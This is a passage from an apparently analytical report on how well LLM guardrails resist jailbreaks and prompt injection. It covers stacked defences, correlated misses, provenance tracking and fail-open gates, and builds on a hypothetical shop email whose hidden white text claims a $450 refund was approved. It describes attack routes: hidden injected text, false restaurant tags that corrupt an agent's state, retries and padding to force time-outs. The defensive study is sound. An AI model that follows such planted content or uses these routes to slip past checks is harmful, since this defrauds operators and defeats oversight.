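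A guardrail's score also depends on the type of attack. *SoK* (2025), a review of guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training), tested several guardrails on 203 prompt injections and found their ability to filter these attacks "modest at best".

Akinrele and Gowda advise operators of applications that retrieve outside content to give more weight to injection tests than to broad tests of harmful requests. That is sensible advice for the shop, but they also note that retrieved documents and tool outputs may differ statistically from the conversational prompts in most test sets. A good score on short injected prompts is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail will catch three hostile lines near the end of a long, polite complaint.

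### Attackers who adapt

Defences that do well on a fixed set of attacks have often done far worse against attackers who adapt to them. Ge's main test used attackers who didn't adapt, but in a smaller test Ge wrote 30 samples specifically to evade detection. Interception fell from 93–98% on the main test to 50% for GPT-4o-mini and 63% for two other judges. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were so few samples and they weren't altered versions of the original attacks. Ge also wrote them in advance, so an attacker who could watch the judge's decisions might do better.

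If detection in the shop's example fell from 95% to 50%, the guardrail would miss 500 attacks instead of 50. It would still block 2,970 legitimate requests, and the share of alarms triggered by real attacks would fall to 14%. The shop might not notice, because its customers would see no change and the total number of alarms would drop by only about 11%.

A persistent attacker can get past a guardrail even if its detection rate stays at 95%. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since near-copies of a blocked message will probably fail too, while variations on a successful one may keep working. A detection rate averaged over a test set therefore doesn't measure the chance of stopping a persistent attacker.

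### What a useful score would include

Akinrele and Gowda want researchers to report detection at fixed, low false-block rates, which would help most readers more than another overall score. Researchers should choose the threshold on separate data and report the false-block rate it produces on the test set, along with the number of attacks and legitimate requests, so that readers can judge the uncertainty. Ge does this for a trial of the full four-layer system, which blocked 16% of 50 legitimate calls. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 29%, which is too wide to tell whether the system is tolerable to use.

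Readers can put their own prevalence into the formula if a paper reports separate error rates, but not if it reports only a single accuracy figure or a result pooled over several datasets. If a paper reported results for each dataset and described the harmless requests in it, an operator could find the dataset closest to its own traffic.

A published score should also come with the name of the model behind the guardrail, the exact text the guardrail received, and the result with the guardrail switched off. *0%, 45%, or 99%* provides these details for WildGuard in front of Pixtral. WildGuard received 100 requests disguised as formal logic, exactly as the attacker sent them. It blocked 30, and Pixtral refused 43 more. Attacks succeeded 31% of the time, down from 51% without the guardrail. WildGuard also blocked 13% of ordinary harmless requests.

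This record is far less flattering but more useful than "blocks 100% of harmful requests", which is true of the same guardrail on plain text. If 1% of an operator's requests were attacks of this disguised kind, and the rest resembled the ordinary harmless set, the guardrail would raise 300 real alarms and 12,870 false ones per 100,000 requests, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Most operators' traffic will differ, but they can substitute their own numbers.

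A publisher should also state whether the attackers knew about the guardrail, whether they could see its decisions, and how many attempts they had. If these details are missing, readers should assume the score was measured against attackers who didn't adapt.

Only the shop itself can measure how often people attack it and which unusual but legitimate emails its customers send. It can estimate its false-block rate by running the guardrail on real requests without letting it block any, as Uber did. Operators using several guardrails also can't calculate the combined miss rate by multiplying the published rates, because the guardrails may miss the same attacks.

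## Do several guardrails together protect as much as their separate scores suggest?

The case for stacking guardrails usually relies on multiplying their miss rates. Suppose each of two guardrails misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, an attack that gets past one guardrail is no more likely than any other attack to get past the other, so the pair misses 10% of 10%, or 1%. Of 1,000 attacks on the shop, 10 would succeed, compared with 100 if it used only one guardrail.

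But the misses may overlap, because some attacks are hard for any detector to recognise. The correlation φ (phi) measures this overlap. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both guardrails miss exactly the same attacks. For two guardrails with the same miss rate *p*:

share of attacks that both miss = *p*² + φ*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 10% and φ = 0.5, the two terms are 1% and 4.5%, so the pair misses 5.5% of attacks, or 55 of the 1,000. The second guardrail stops 45 of the 100 attacks that the first one misses, but a team that multiplied the published rates would expect it to stop 90.

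Stacking guardrails can also block more legitimate requests, because each request has to pass every gate. Five gates that each wrongly block 2% of legitimate requests, independently of one another, together block 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. The shop would turn away about 9,500 of its 99,000 legitimate requests, compared with 1,980 for a single gate. If all five gates wrongly blocked the same requests, the total would stay at 2%. The ideal addition to a stack would therefore miss different attacks from the existing guardrails but wrongly block the same legitimate requests. Few guardrails are likely to do both, since one that judges requests in a new way will probably also wrongly block different legitimate requests.

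### A seven-member stack under attack

*Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, August 2026) measured both effects in a stack of seven defences. A revised version, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, adds repeated runs and more controls, and replaces many of the original figures.

Two of the seven defences inspect only the wording of a prompt. One flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the other flags unusual tokens. Two more are probes, small classifiers that read the main model's activations, one at an early layer and the other at a middle layer. The fifth is a guard model with 8 billion parameters that classifies prompts and responses. The sixth is a priming prompt, which adds instructions that encourage refusal. The seventh is an aggregator, which sends several altered copies of the user's prompt to the model and returns an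 answer that agrees with the majority. These last two do not block anything themselves.

The researchers put these defences around Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training, and later around Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily. They used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and 100 harmless ones matched to them. The attacker was a search program that adapted its prompts to each defence. It ran three times from different random starting points, for a total of 300 attempts per configuration.

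They measured three quantities:

- whether two defences are vulnerable to the same harmful requests when a separate attacker targets each of them
- whether two defences fail on exactly the same prompt
- how often an attacker beats the assembled stack

Another LLM, which took no part in the search, graded each response five times, and the majority grade was used. When it declined to judge a response, a second grader from a different developer did so. One author also labelled 618 responses by hand, without seeing the grades, and counted more successful attacks than the graders had, so the automatic figures may be a little low.

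With no defence, attacks on Vicuna succeeded 74% of the time. The guard model cut that to 3%, and the aggregator cut it to 65%. The other five defences made no detectable difference.

For pairs that left out the guard model, the correlation across harmful requests was between 0.49 and 0.65. This is not strong evidence that the defences share weaknesses, because when the researchers ran the attack repeatedly with no defence, the successes of any two runs had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of defences exceeded that by more than 0.03, and the no-defence figure itself varied by 0.09 depending on which runs the researchers compared.

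The researchers then gave every defence the same 800 attack prompts. The filter for improbable text and the early probe blocked none of them, so the model's own answers came through both times. This gave the two defences a correlation of 1.00, which would normally mean that they share a blind spot completely. Two other defences blocked only 7 and 30 of the prompts. The researchers had set these detectors to flag about 1% of ordinary instructions, and at that setting they did almost nothing against this attacker. Including the undefended model in any repeat of the measurement would make it possible to tell an inactive defence from a correlated one.

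On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe was far from inactive, blocking 514 of 800 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway.

### The assembled stack

To predict how a stack of guardrails would perform, Alotaibi and colleagues counted the requests on which every guardrail in it had failed when tested separately. This estimate is more careful than multiplying the separate failure rates because it accounts for measured overlap. They then attacked each stack as a whole. The table gives the share of attempts on Vicuna that succeeded.

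| Stack | Best member alone | Predicted from separate tests | Attacked as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable-text filter and token statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Token statistic and aggregator | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| Six members, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven members | 3% | 2% | 2% |

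The six-member stack let through 57.3% of attacks, compared with the 47.3% predicted from separate tests of its members. It did better than its strongest member alone by about 7 percentage points, less than half the predicted improvement. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. With the guard model included, too few attacks succeeded to distinguish the full stack from the guard model by itself.

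Simply multiplying the six separate attack success rates would have been far less accurate. It gives about 14%, a quarter of the measured figure, because it counts attacks that failed through the model's resistance or the attacker's mistakes as if the defences had stopped them. Even six defences that did nothing would get a combined rate of 16%, since each would show the undefended rate of 74%.

Alotaibi and colleagues attribute the gap between 47.3% and 57.3% to interactions between members, but chance in the attack probably explains much of it too. The improbable-text filter and the token statistic blocked almost none of the adaptive prompts, so they could hardly interact, yet their pair also did worse than predicted. The prediction counts a request as lost only if two separate searches both succeed, while an attacker facing the pair needs only one successful search. Two searches against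 the undefended model, each with a 74% success rate and a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67% of requests, which is close to the prediction for most of the pairs. Whatever the cause, such a prediction will make an operator too optimistic, but the whole gap shouldn't be taken as evidence that defences weaken one another.

The evidence of interaction is much stronger for harmless requests. Vicuna alone refused 8 of the 100, and Vicuna with the guard model refused 26. In separate tests, the seven members refused a total of 60 different requests. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no member had refused alone. The researchers attribute this to the priming prompt and the aggregator, which change what the model generates and therefore alter the activations that the probes read. The stack also refused 398 of 400 harmless requests from a separate benchmark designed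 to detect excessive refusal.

If the seven members had refused harmless requests independently of one another, together they would have refused 81%. Their refusals overlapped in the separate tests, which implied a lower total, but assembling the members added more refusals than the overlap had removed. An operator who moved from the guard model alone to all seven members would see successful attacks fall from 3.0% to 2.3%, a difference that could easily be chance, and refusals of harmless requests rise from 26% to 83%.

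### Why the defences fail together

The first version of the paper proposed that the cause might be a weakness in the model's safety training that all seven defences depend on, since they surround the same model. If so, adding more defences around the model would not remove the problem. The revision no longer makes this claim.

The correlation arises mainly because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. When the researchers held each request's difficulty constant, 71% of the average correlation disappeared; the share was 83% with a second statistical method. The rest is too small to distinguish from randomness in the attack. The benchmark and the shared grader may also contribute. The experiment didn't test the original idea, which would require keeping the defences fixed and changing the safety training of the model behind them.

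Even the two probes, which have the most similar design, offer little support. Their correlation was the highest of any pair, but the early probe seems to detect topics more than danger, because it separated two harmless collections of text better than it separated harmful requests from harmless ones. An earlier version of the work also had a random-number fault that could make attacks on two inactive defences replay the same search, so the defences appeared to fail together. The revision gives each search its own random seed.

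The results also depend on the attacker. When the researchers replaced their search program with another automated attacker, the guard model's failure rate rose from 3% to 19%, although the new attacker made only about a thirtieth as many attempts. The improbable-text filter blocked every prompt from an older type of attack and none from the adaptive search. On Llama-2, which is much harder to attack, the prediction was again too optimistic. The six-member stack let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with a predicted 1.3%.

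The study covers single-message jailbreaks on two small and now old models. It doesn't cover prompt injection, so the shop can't use the percentages to predict how several filters would handle the lamp email. The method also works badly for guardrails that hardly ever fail, because researchers have too few failures to measure whether they coincide with other guardrails' failures.

### Rules and LLM judges

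Guardrails can vary more for an agent's tool calls than for a chat, because ordinary code can check tool calls without consulting a model. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) tests whether this variety makes the guardrails' misses more independent. It compares its results with an earlier study of a seven-layer jailbreak defence, but that study is Alotaibi and colleagues' paper under its first title, so it doesn't count as a third measurement.

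Yang used 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of them labeled as ones to block. A rule layer compares the text of each action with 174 patterns. Four LLM judges, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, read the action and answer "allow", "warn", "block" or "review". They do not see each case's written description, because it often reveals the danger.

Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the 560 dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, about 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% (29) did, which implies a correlation of about 0.43 between their misses. The rule layer alone missed 13.4%, but only 7 actions (1.3%) got past both it and Opus, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

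Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(average miss rate)

The average is the geometric mean of the members' miss rates. For Haiku and Opus, ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so the pair protects about as well as 1.3 independent layers. Two independent layers would score 2. Complete overlap would score 1 if the miss rates were equal, and a little more if they weren't.

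If a "review" verdict counts as a failure to stop the action, pairs of judges were worth between 1.22 and 1.44 layers, and the rule layer with one judge was worth between 1.86 and 2.09. All four judges together were worth 1.65 layers and let through 19 of the 560 actions, while the rule layer with any single judge let through between 7 and 14. Using judges from different companies made little difference. Pairs that combined a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, with one of the others were worth between 1.26 and 1.34 layers.

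A guardrail's separate score was a poor guide to what it added to the stack. Yang added patterns for cloud systems to the rule layer, which cut that layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But a panel of three judges was already catching every action the rules newly caught, so the stack as a whole caught no more than before.

Several conclusions also changed depending on whether a "review" answer counted as catching a dangerous action. GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those answers counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. An operator can use the lower figure only if a person examines the actions marked for review in time.

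The judges' separate scores were also unstable. Two collections both recorded the judge as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the judge wrongly flagged 6 of 379 legitimate actions in one and 76 in the other, which used slightly different prompts and delivery. The contrast between the two kinds of pair was more stable. In the newer collection, pairs of judges were worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rule layer paired with a judge was worth 1.88 to 2.18.

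### What remains uncertain about independence

Yang found no correlation between the rule layer and the judges but doesn't claim they are independent. A formal test required the data to rule out anything more than a modest association, and no pair passed after correction for multiple tests. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the data were compatible with anything from a strong negative association to a very strong positive one, because only two actions were missed by both.

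The rule layer also had an advantage in two of the three collections of actions. Yang created the software it belongs to, and the project tuned the rules on one collection and patched them using another. The rule layer missed about 6% of dangerous actions in each of those. It missed 52.9% in the third, which covers cloud systems and wasn't used to write the rules. At that rate, even if the two layers' misses were independent, the rule layer would let through about half of the dangerous actions the judge missed.

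On another research team's set of risky shell commands, every layer missed most cases, and the misses of the rule layer and a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Pairs of judges did worse, but this result is still much weaker than the main one. None of these tests used actions adapted to evade the checks. An attacker who knows the rule layer's patterns can avoid them and could also choose actions that the judge tends to pass, so the joint miss rate might not stay low.

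Yang also notes that the correlations between judges resemble those in the August paper, which ranged from 0.30 to 0.75, but those figures come from the paper's first version. In the revision, pairs that include the guard model have correlations of 0.11 or less, and the other pairs' correlations are no higher than those the attack produces with no defence. The resemblance is therefore weak support for any general rule about how strongly defences overlap.

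Both papers recommend measuring the assembled stack. Yang also recommends choosing defences that work by different mechanisms, and cites the August paper for this two-step approach. Alotaibi and colleagues now say that their correlations can't show which defences are near-substitutes, so the advice on choosing defences depends mostly on evidence from Yang's one rule layer.

### Four layers on paper

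Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, illustrate the protection a team would calculate if it assumed that all its guardrails were independent. Their example is an insurer's assistant that answers questions from policy documents and claims notes. It has four layers: the model's own training and instructions, classifiers on input and output, access controls on documents, and a split between two models. A quarantined model with no permissions reads outside documents and passes only a structured summary to the model that can use tools.

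The detection rates are illustrative assumptions. For a direct injection, the model refuses 60% of attempts, the input classifier stops 70% and the output filter stops 50%. Multiplying the miss rates, 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, gives 6% of attempts getting through. For an indirect injection, the model alone lets through 80%. Adding the input classifier lowers that only to 76%, because it can't read retrieved documents. The output filter then lowers it to 42%, and the split between models lowers it to 4.2%. The classifiers block 4.9% of legitimate requests.

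Darapaneni and colleagues also ran a simulation of 2,000 requests per class, which agreed with the formula to within 1.5 percentage points. The simulation used the same chosen rates as the formula, so it checks the calculation but can't show whether real misses are independent. They acknowledge this and explain where independence would fail. The same input may fool both the assistant and a judge built on the same family of models. Two classifiers trained on English may both miss an attack in transliterated Telugu. An attacker who gets through the channel between the two models defeats the separation altogether.

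If the layers' misses overlapped completely in this example, a stack would do only as well as its best layer, leaving a residual of 30% instead of 6% for direct injections and 10% instead of 4.2% for indirect ones. The 6% therefore depends heavily on the misses being independent, while the case for separating the models depends mainly on whether the separation really stops 90% of indirect injections.

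The false-block figure has a similar weakness, because it combines the two classifiers' error rates as if the classifiers acted separately and changed nothing else. That may be reasonable for plain filters, but in the August experiment, the guardrails that altered the prompt or the generation produced refusals that this kind of calculation leaves out.

### When another layer helps

Another layer is most useful when the existing ones can't catch the attack at all. In the insurance example, a request for a document the user isn't allowed to read passes the model and both classifiers every time. Only the access control stops it, so that layer is justified without knowing how its failures correlate with the others'. For the same reason, a shop that checks only the clerk's message would gain far more from a filter on retrieved emails than from a second filter on that message.

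Yang's evidence also makes it reasonable to add a layer that works by a different mechanism, provided it is competent in the area where the operator needs it. For the shop, that would mean combining an LLM judge with fixed rules on tool calls. But an average miss rate describes a fixed limit poorly. The $500 rule never stops the $450 refund in the lamp email, and multiplying the rule's average miss rate by the email filter's would hide this.

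Several similar judges can still be worth running when catching one more attack matters more than the added delay and false blocks. Haiku and Opus together missed about half as many dangerous actions as either did alone. A second judge may also help when the attackers change, since even the guard model that stopped 97% of one attacker's attempts stopped only 81% of another's. A team that wants this protection has to test with more than one kind of attack, or it will see no benefit from the second judge and may remove it.

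The useful comparison is between the combined guardrails and the best single guardrail, on the same attacks and the same legitimate requests. The test has to be fairly large, because chance could make it hard to distinguish different miss rates in a small one. With 100 attacks, a joint miss rate of 1% would produce about one miss, and a rate of 5.5% about five or six.

If every guardrail in the stack only filters, a team can measure false blocks with a trial like Uber's, on real requests with blocking turned off, because the combined log gives the whole stack's rate. If any guardrail rewrites the prompt or changes how the model answers, the team has to run the whole stack on legitimate requests, because separate logs can undercount refusals. In the August experiment, separate logs would have recorded 60 refusals out of 100, while customers would have seen 83.

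## How do separate controls have to be connected?

A gate that returns only "allow" or "block" discards most of what it detected. A content filter might assign a 40% probability that an email is hostile, which is too low to justify blocking a customer's complaint but high enough to justify delaying a refund based on that email. The refund gate can use that probability only if the software passes it along.

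Five kinds of information have to travel with a request:

- provenance labels, which identify who wrote each piece of content
- warnings from earlier gates
- the user's identity and permissions
- the version of the policy that each gate applied
- the decisions that gates and people have made so far

### From the hostile email to the refund

The shop's order record shows that the customer is owed $38, while the white text in the email claims that management has approved $450. Suppose the shop attaches a record to the clerk's request, and every gate adds to that record. This design is hypothetical, though published systems contain most of its parts.

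| Step | What the software adds to the record | What a later gate can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's request | The clerk's identity, her $500 refund limit and the order number | Refuse calls about other orders or above her limit |
| Email retrieved | The author: a customer, outside the shop | Give no weight to the email's claims about management |
| Content filter | A suspicious score, below the level for blocking | Require a person's approval before any payment |
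| Order looked up | The shop's own data: $38 due | Compare this with the amount in the refund call |
| Refund call | $450 requested, a figure found only in the email | Hold the call |
| Approval | The person's decision, the exact amount and the policy version | Refuse to pay if the amount or the policy has changed since |
| Reply | The refund decision | Stop a reply that leaves the refund out |

The permission rule still allows the $450, but with the record, the refund gate can hold the call on two other grounds. The approval screen can also show "amount taken from the customer's email" beside the figure, which gives the approver something to judge.

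The policy version matters because a call may wait for approval. If the shop lowers its refund limit in the meantime, the software should check the call again before paying.

The record has to stay outside the prompt, in software the model can't edit, because attackers can imitate any label that is only text. The record is hardest to maintain when data passes through the model. Code can label the email on its way in, but the model returns a refund call containing the number 450, with nothing to show where it came from. Searching the inputs for "450" would work here but not for an amount the model had calculated.

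### Labels that disagree

Alam and colleagues' prompt gateway already keeps part of such a record, since it labels each part of the prompt with its source and rank. It can also strip a false marker such as "system:" from a retrieved document and forward the rest. Its checks take a median of 0.04 milliseconds. They finish before the request reaches the model, so the shop would need more code to pass the labels to the refund gate.

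Labels from different products may also conflict. Alam and colleagues rank the user above retrieved documents, while Ahmed and colleagues do the reverse. Each order makes some sense in its original setting. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, tested a public chatbot whose documents were mostly the operator's own product information. In the shop, however, their order would rank a customer's email above the clerk. If the shop combined the two products, the gates would contradict each other even if every label arrived intact.

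The label "retrieved" is too broad, because the shop retrieves both its own refund rules and the customer's email. A useful label has to identify who wrote the text, not just how it arrived.

### Passing on a warning

Ahmed and colleagues' chatbot defence passes a warning from its first layer to its third. The first layer compares the user's message with known attack phrases and scores it with a trained classifier. It blocks messages with high scores and lets those with middling scores through with an anomaly flag. The second layer labels the parts of the prompt and scans retrieved documents. The third checks the model's answer and sends it to a person for review if the first layer flagged the message.

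This connection wouldn't help with the lamp email, because the flag depends on the user's message and the clerk's message is innocent. The second layer can mark a suspicious document, but it puts that mark in the prompt for the model to read and doesn't pass it to the third layer. Some warnings about the user's message may get lost too. Ahmed and colleagues write that a match with a known attack phrase can also raise the flag, but in their published pseudocode only the classifier's score does so.

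They tested every combination of the three layers, averaging the results over three models:

| Layers switched on | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate requests blocked or altered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
| Input check | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Prompt labels and document scan | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Output check | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Input check and prompt labels | 31.5% | 5.8% |
| Input and output checks | 26.7% | 6.9% |
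| Prompt labels and output check | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

The full system wasn't tested with only the flag switched off, so the results can't isolate the flag's effect. The indirect evidence doesn't suggest that it helps. If each layer removed the same proportion of attacks regardless of which others were running, the input and output checks together would let through 23.9% of attacks. They let through 26.7%, even though they share the flag. The same calculation predicts 28.0% for the prompt labels and output check, which don't share the flag, but they let through only 22.4%.

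Two other claims in the paper need caution. Ahmed and colleagues write that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the individual contributions, but the three layers' separate reductions add up to 79.6 percentage points, and the full system achieved 60.1. It is also odd that the full system wrongly blocked 4.8% of legitimate requests when the input check alone blocked 5.1%. That check runs first, on the raw message, so adding later layers shouldn't reduce the number of requests it stops. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the drop to the second layer leaving fewer injections for the third to examine, but legitimate requests contain no injections.

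### Checking tool results and checking tool calls

The shop could check the content coming in from its tools, the calls going out to them, or both. Ge's LLM judge compares each outgoing call only with the user's task. In the shop, a $450 refund is consistent with the task "settle whatever we owe," so the judge would need the order record to detect that anything was wrong.

Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh (2026) showed in *PIPES* that giving the judge more to read doesn't necessarily solve this. Their version of the check reads the task's recent history as well as the request and the call. In their example, a user asks an agent to order mild rice noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. Honest Bowl is rated 4.5 and Attacker Noodles is rated 3.9. The owner of Attacker Noodles can edit only the restaurant's descriptive tags, and uses them to claim a platform rating of 4.9.

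The tags contain no instruction, so a filter has no obvious injection to find. The agent accepts the false rating and orders from Attacker Noodles. The check on outgoing calls reads the same false rating in the history and approves the order as exactly what the user wanted. The NVIDIA researchers call this a state-corruption attack.

The PIPES defence examines tool results before the agent reads them. It checks whether each piece of content is the right kind of information for where it appears, and whether it contradicts a more trusted source. For a field with a fixed purpose, such as a restaurant's tags, developers write a short contract stating who controls the field and what it may describe. Ordinary code checks numbers and fixed options, and an LLM checks free text.

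Emails and web pages can be about almost anything, so the LLM also reads the agent's reason for requesting them. If the agent opened an inbox to find a login code from GitHub, a message from someone else with different instructions fails both checks. PIPES only identifies the offending content. The operator chooses whether to remove it, add a warning, block the whole result or ask a person.

Kariyappa and colleagues compared PIPES with three other defences. The first was the check on outgoing calls. The second, PromptArmor, removes injected instructions from tool results. The third, DRIFT, also removes injected text, but it draws up a plan with the fewest permissions the task needs and checks each call against that plan as well.

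The attacker, an LLM, had up to ten attempts at each case and could read the reasoning of both the agent and the defence. Of the cases, 135 came from VitaBench, which covers deliveries, in-store services and travel booking, and 60 came from AgentDyn, which covers shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. The table gives averages over each benchmark's three areas, with the agent running on Gemma 4 31B.

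| Defence | What it checks | Successful attacks, VitaBench | Successful attacks, AgentDyn | Tasks completed with no attack, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 89% | 80% | 97% |
| LLM check on calls | Tool calls | 39% | 3% | 80% |
| PromptArmor | Tool results | 19% | 48% | 97% |
| DRIFT | Both | 18% | 5% | 82% |
| PIPES | Tool results | 3% | 2% | 100% |

A gate's position doesn't determine how well it works. The check on calls stopped nearly every AgentDyn attack but missed more than a third of those in VitaBench, while PromptArmor did better on VitaBench than on AgentDyn. The check on calls probably missed more VitaBench attacks because they seek a variation on the user's request, such as the same meal from another restaurant, so the call looks authorised. The $450 refund is the same kind of attack.

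PIPES did best overall and cut successful attacks on a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from 21.6% to 1.1%. These are good results against an attacker with a lot of inside information. But the researchers were testing their own design, and the attacker used Gemma throughout, so a stronger model might find more ways through. Each area of AgentDyn had only 20 cases, and zero successes in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%. The researchers also didn't test PIPES combined with the check on calls, which is the arrangement the shop would probably want.

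PIPES can justifiably flag the lamp email, because a customer may report a broken lamp but has no authority to say what management has approved. In the tests, however, PIPES removed a whole email if any part of it broke the rules. The shop's agent would lose the complaint along with the white text, so it couldn't answer the customer. Kariyappa and colleagues measured task completion only without attacks, so we don't know how often removing whole emails would prevent the agent from completing a legitimate task. A warning or a request for approval would preserve the email, but the paper leaves those options to future work.

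PIPES doesn't check whether a plausible statement is true either. A customer who falsely reports a broken lamp would pass.

### Making the plan before reading the email

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, limits what untrusted content can do instead of trying to recognise attacks. According to Kariyappa and colleagues' summary, it derives the control flow (the sequence of steps) from trusted input before processing any untrusted values.

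For the shop, the plan would come only from the clerk's sentence: find the latest email about order 4417, look up the order, work out what is due, refund it and reply. The email could supply information to these steps, but however the attacker worded it, it couldn't add another step, such as sending the customer list to an outside address.

But the clerk asked for a refund, so the plan already includes one, and the email might still influence the amount. To prevent that, the software has to track where each value came from as well as the order of the steps. A rule that the refund amount must come from the order record would reject 450 regardless of what the email claimed. Fides, another design from 2025, does this kind of tracking by enforcing confidentiality and integrity labels on data.

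Making the plan first is awkward when the right step depends on what the agent reads. If the customer turns out to want a replacement lamp, a plan that contains only a refund won't help. Wang and colleagues found the same difficulty in 34 of 41 published defences.

Kariyappa and colleagues didn't run CaMeL, but their results for DRIFT give some idea of how much a restrictive plan can reduce task completion. With Gemma and no attacks, DRIFT lowered the completion rate from 95% to 75% for shopping tasks and from 95% to 70% for GitHub tasks. The rate for everyday tasks stayed at 100%. DRIFT combines planning with other checks, so these figures aren't an estimate for CaMeL.

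### One rule in several places

Policy drift occurs when someone updates a rule at one gate but not at another. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example in which three teams maintain a jailbreak check at the model gateway, in the agent and at the tools. When the company changes the threshold, the new value reaches the gateway and the tools but not the agent. Nothing crashes, because each gate still does what its configuration specifies.

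The shop's refund limit could easily appear in the agent's instructions, on the approval screen and in the rule at the tool gateway. Suppose the shop lowers it from $500 to $300. If someone forgets to update the instructions, the agent will propose refunds that the gateway blocks. Forgetting to update the gateway is worse, because a $450 refund will still go out.

Chen and colleagues propose writing the policy once, in a small language, and having a compiler generate the configuration or code for every gate. The language has no loops or stored state, which lets the compiler confirm that every request reaches a decision, every name refers to something that exists, and no rule is unreachable because an earlier one always applies first. Each generated file carries the same hash of the source, so a simple automated comparison can find a gate still running an old version.

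The compiler's guarantees depend on the kind of condition in a rule. It can fully analyse a condition such as the user's role. It can analyse conditions based on similarity of meaning only under assumptions about how the model represents text. It can't analyse a trained classifier at all, so operators have to test those rules on examples.

But consistency also means that a bad threshold affects every gate at once. Even a good threshold may not suit every gate, since one that works for clerks' short messages may work poorly for customers' emails. The shop might reasonably want one source for its policy and a separate threshold for each gate.

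The compiler also doesn't ensure a safe default. It requires every set of rules to end with a branch for all remaining cases, but whoever writes the rules can set that branch to "allow". A request can reach the default branch by accident when two competing interpretations of it get equal scores, because neither wins.

Only the part of this system that chooses a model for each request is in production. Chen and colleagues built prototypes for two agent frameworks. They also generated gates for tool calls and tool results but didn't connect them to a running server. They call their work a position paper and report no measurements on real traffic. They concede that the approach isn't worth the effort for a single model with a single tool and no compliance requirements.

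Vendrell Farreny and colleagues would avoid much of the problem by sending all traffic through one firewall, which would hold the session history and apply the policy to prompts, tool calls and tool results. They suggest placing it in front of the application, between the application and its models and tools, or beside each service. With the last option, the operator would again have to keep several firewalls consistent. The design is also only a proposal, and a fault in the one firewall would affect every request.

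### When a gate doesn't answer

A gate that depends on an LLM can be slow or unavailable. If the gate fails open, the request continues without a verdict; if it fails closed, the request stops.

How often this happens depends on the time limit. In Ge's tests, GPT-4o-mini took a median of 1.0 to 1.1 seconds to judge a tool call, depending on the language. The slowest 1% of judgements took more than 2.9 seconds in Chinese and 3.7 in English. A one-second limit would have cut off more than half of the checks, while a four-second limit would have cut off fewer than 1%.

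In the earlier example of 100,000 requests, the guardrail catches 95% of the 1,000 attacks and wrongly blocks 3% of the 99,000 legitimate requests. Suppose 2% of its checks time out at random. Failing open lets through 19 attacks that the guardrail would have caught, while failing closed stops about 1,920 legitimate requests that it would have passed, or roughly 100 for each attack prevented.

That looks like a poor trade for answering questions about delivery times but a sensible one for large payments. Attackers may also be able to cause time-outs. If long messages slow the check down, an attacker can pad an email until the check times out, and a gate that fails open will then let the email through.

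Vendrell Farreny and colleagues advise against failing open. When detectors degrade or time runs short, they recommend stricter rules or human review, safe defaults for sensitive tools, and an alert to the operator. They don't report testing this advice. Kariyappa and colleagues included one defence that fails closed in a limited sense. Their version of PromptArmor withheld a tool result when it couldn't safely remove the injected text, but they didn't measure that behaviour separately. Ahmed and colleagues' published pseudocode has no branch for a classifier that returns nothing.

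The shop could reasonably let the agent keep reading and drafting when the email filter times out, but require approval for any refund. The refund gate can apply this rule only if it receives "not checked" as a separate value. Many programs would treat a missing result as no warning, so the unchecked email would appear to have passed.

### What the agent may do by default

Authorisation determines what an agent can do when every detector has failed. In 2026 AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published joint guidance for companies that run or are building agents. AWS's *Agentic security* introduces the guidance as a chapter in an eBook on cloud security, and Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes its main recommendations.

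The guidance calls denying tool calls by default the most critical design pattern for securing agents, and names Cedar and Open Policy Agent as policy engines that can enforce it. Even if a hostile email took over the model, the engine would refuse calls to any tool for which the shop had written no rule, but it would still allow the $450 because the shop's rule permits it.

Access to data should also follow the user's permissions. The guidance recommends applying them when the application searches for records, and filtering the results before they enter the prompt. If the clerk can't open a record in the shop's ordinary software, the agent shouldn't be able to retrieve it for her. Telling the model in the system prompt not to reveal the record is much weaker, because the model already has the text and an attacker may persuade it to ignore the instruction.

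The guidance also warns against combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send messages outside the system in one agent. The shop's agent has all three, because it looks up customers' records, reads their emails and writes back. The shop could separate them by having a component with no tools read the emails and pass only a few fixed fields to the agent, such as the order number and the type of complaint.

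High-impact actions should go to a person no matter how confident the system is, while low-impact actions can run unattended when confidence is high. The shop would have to decide whether $38 counts as low impact. Help Net Security reports no test results for any of these recommendations.

### Whose permissions does the agent use?

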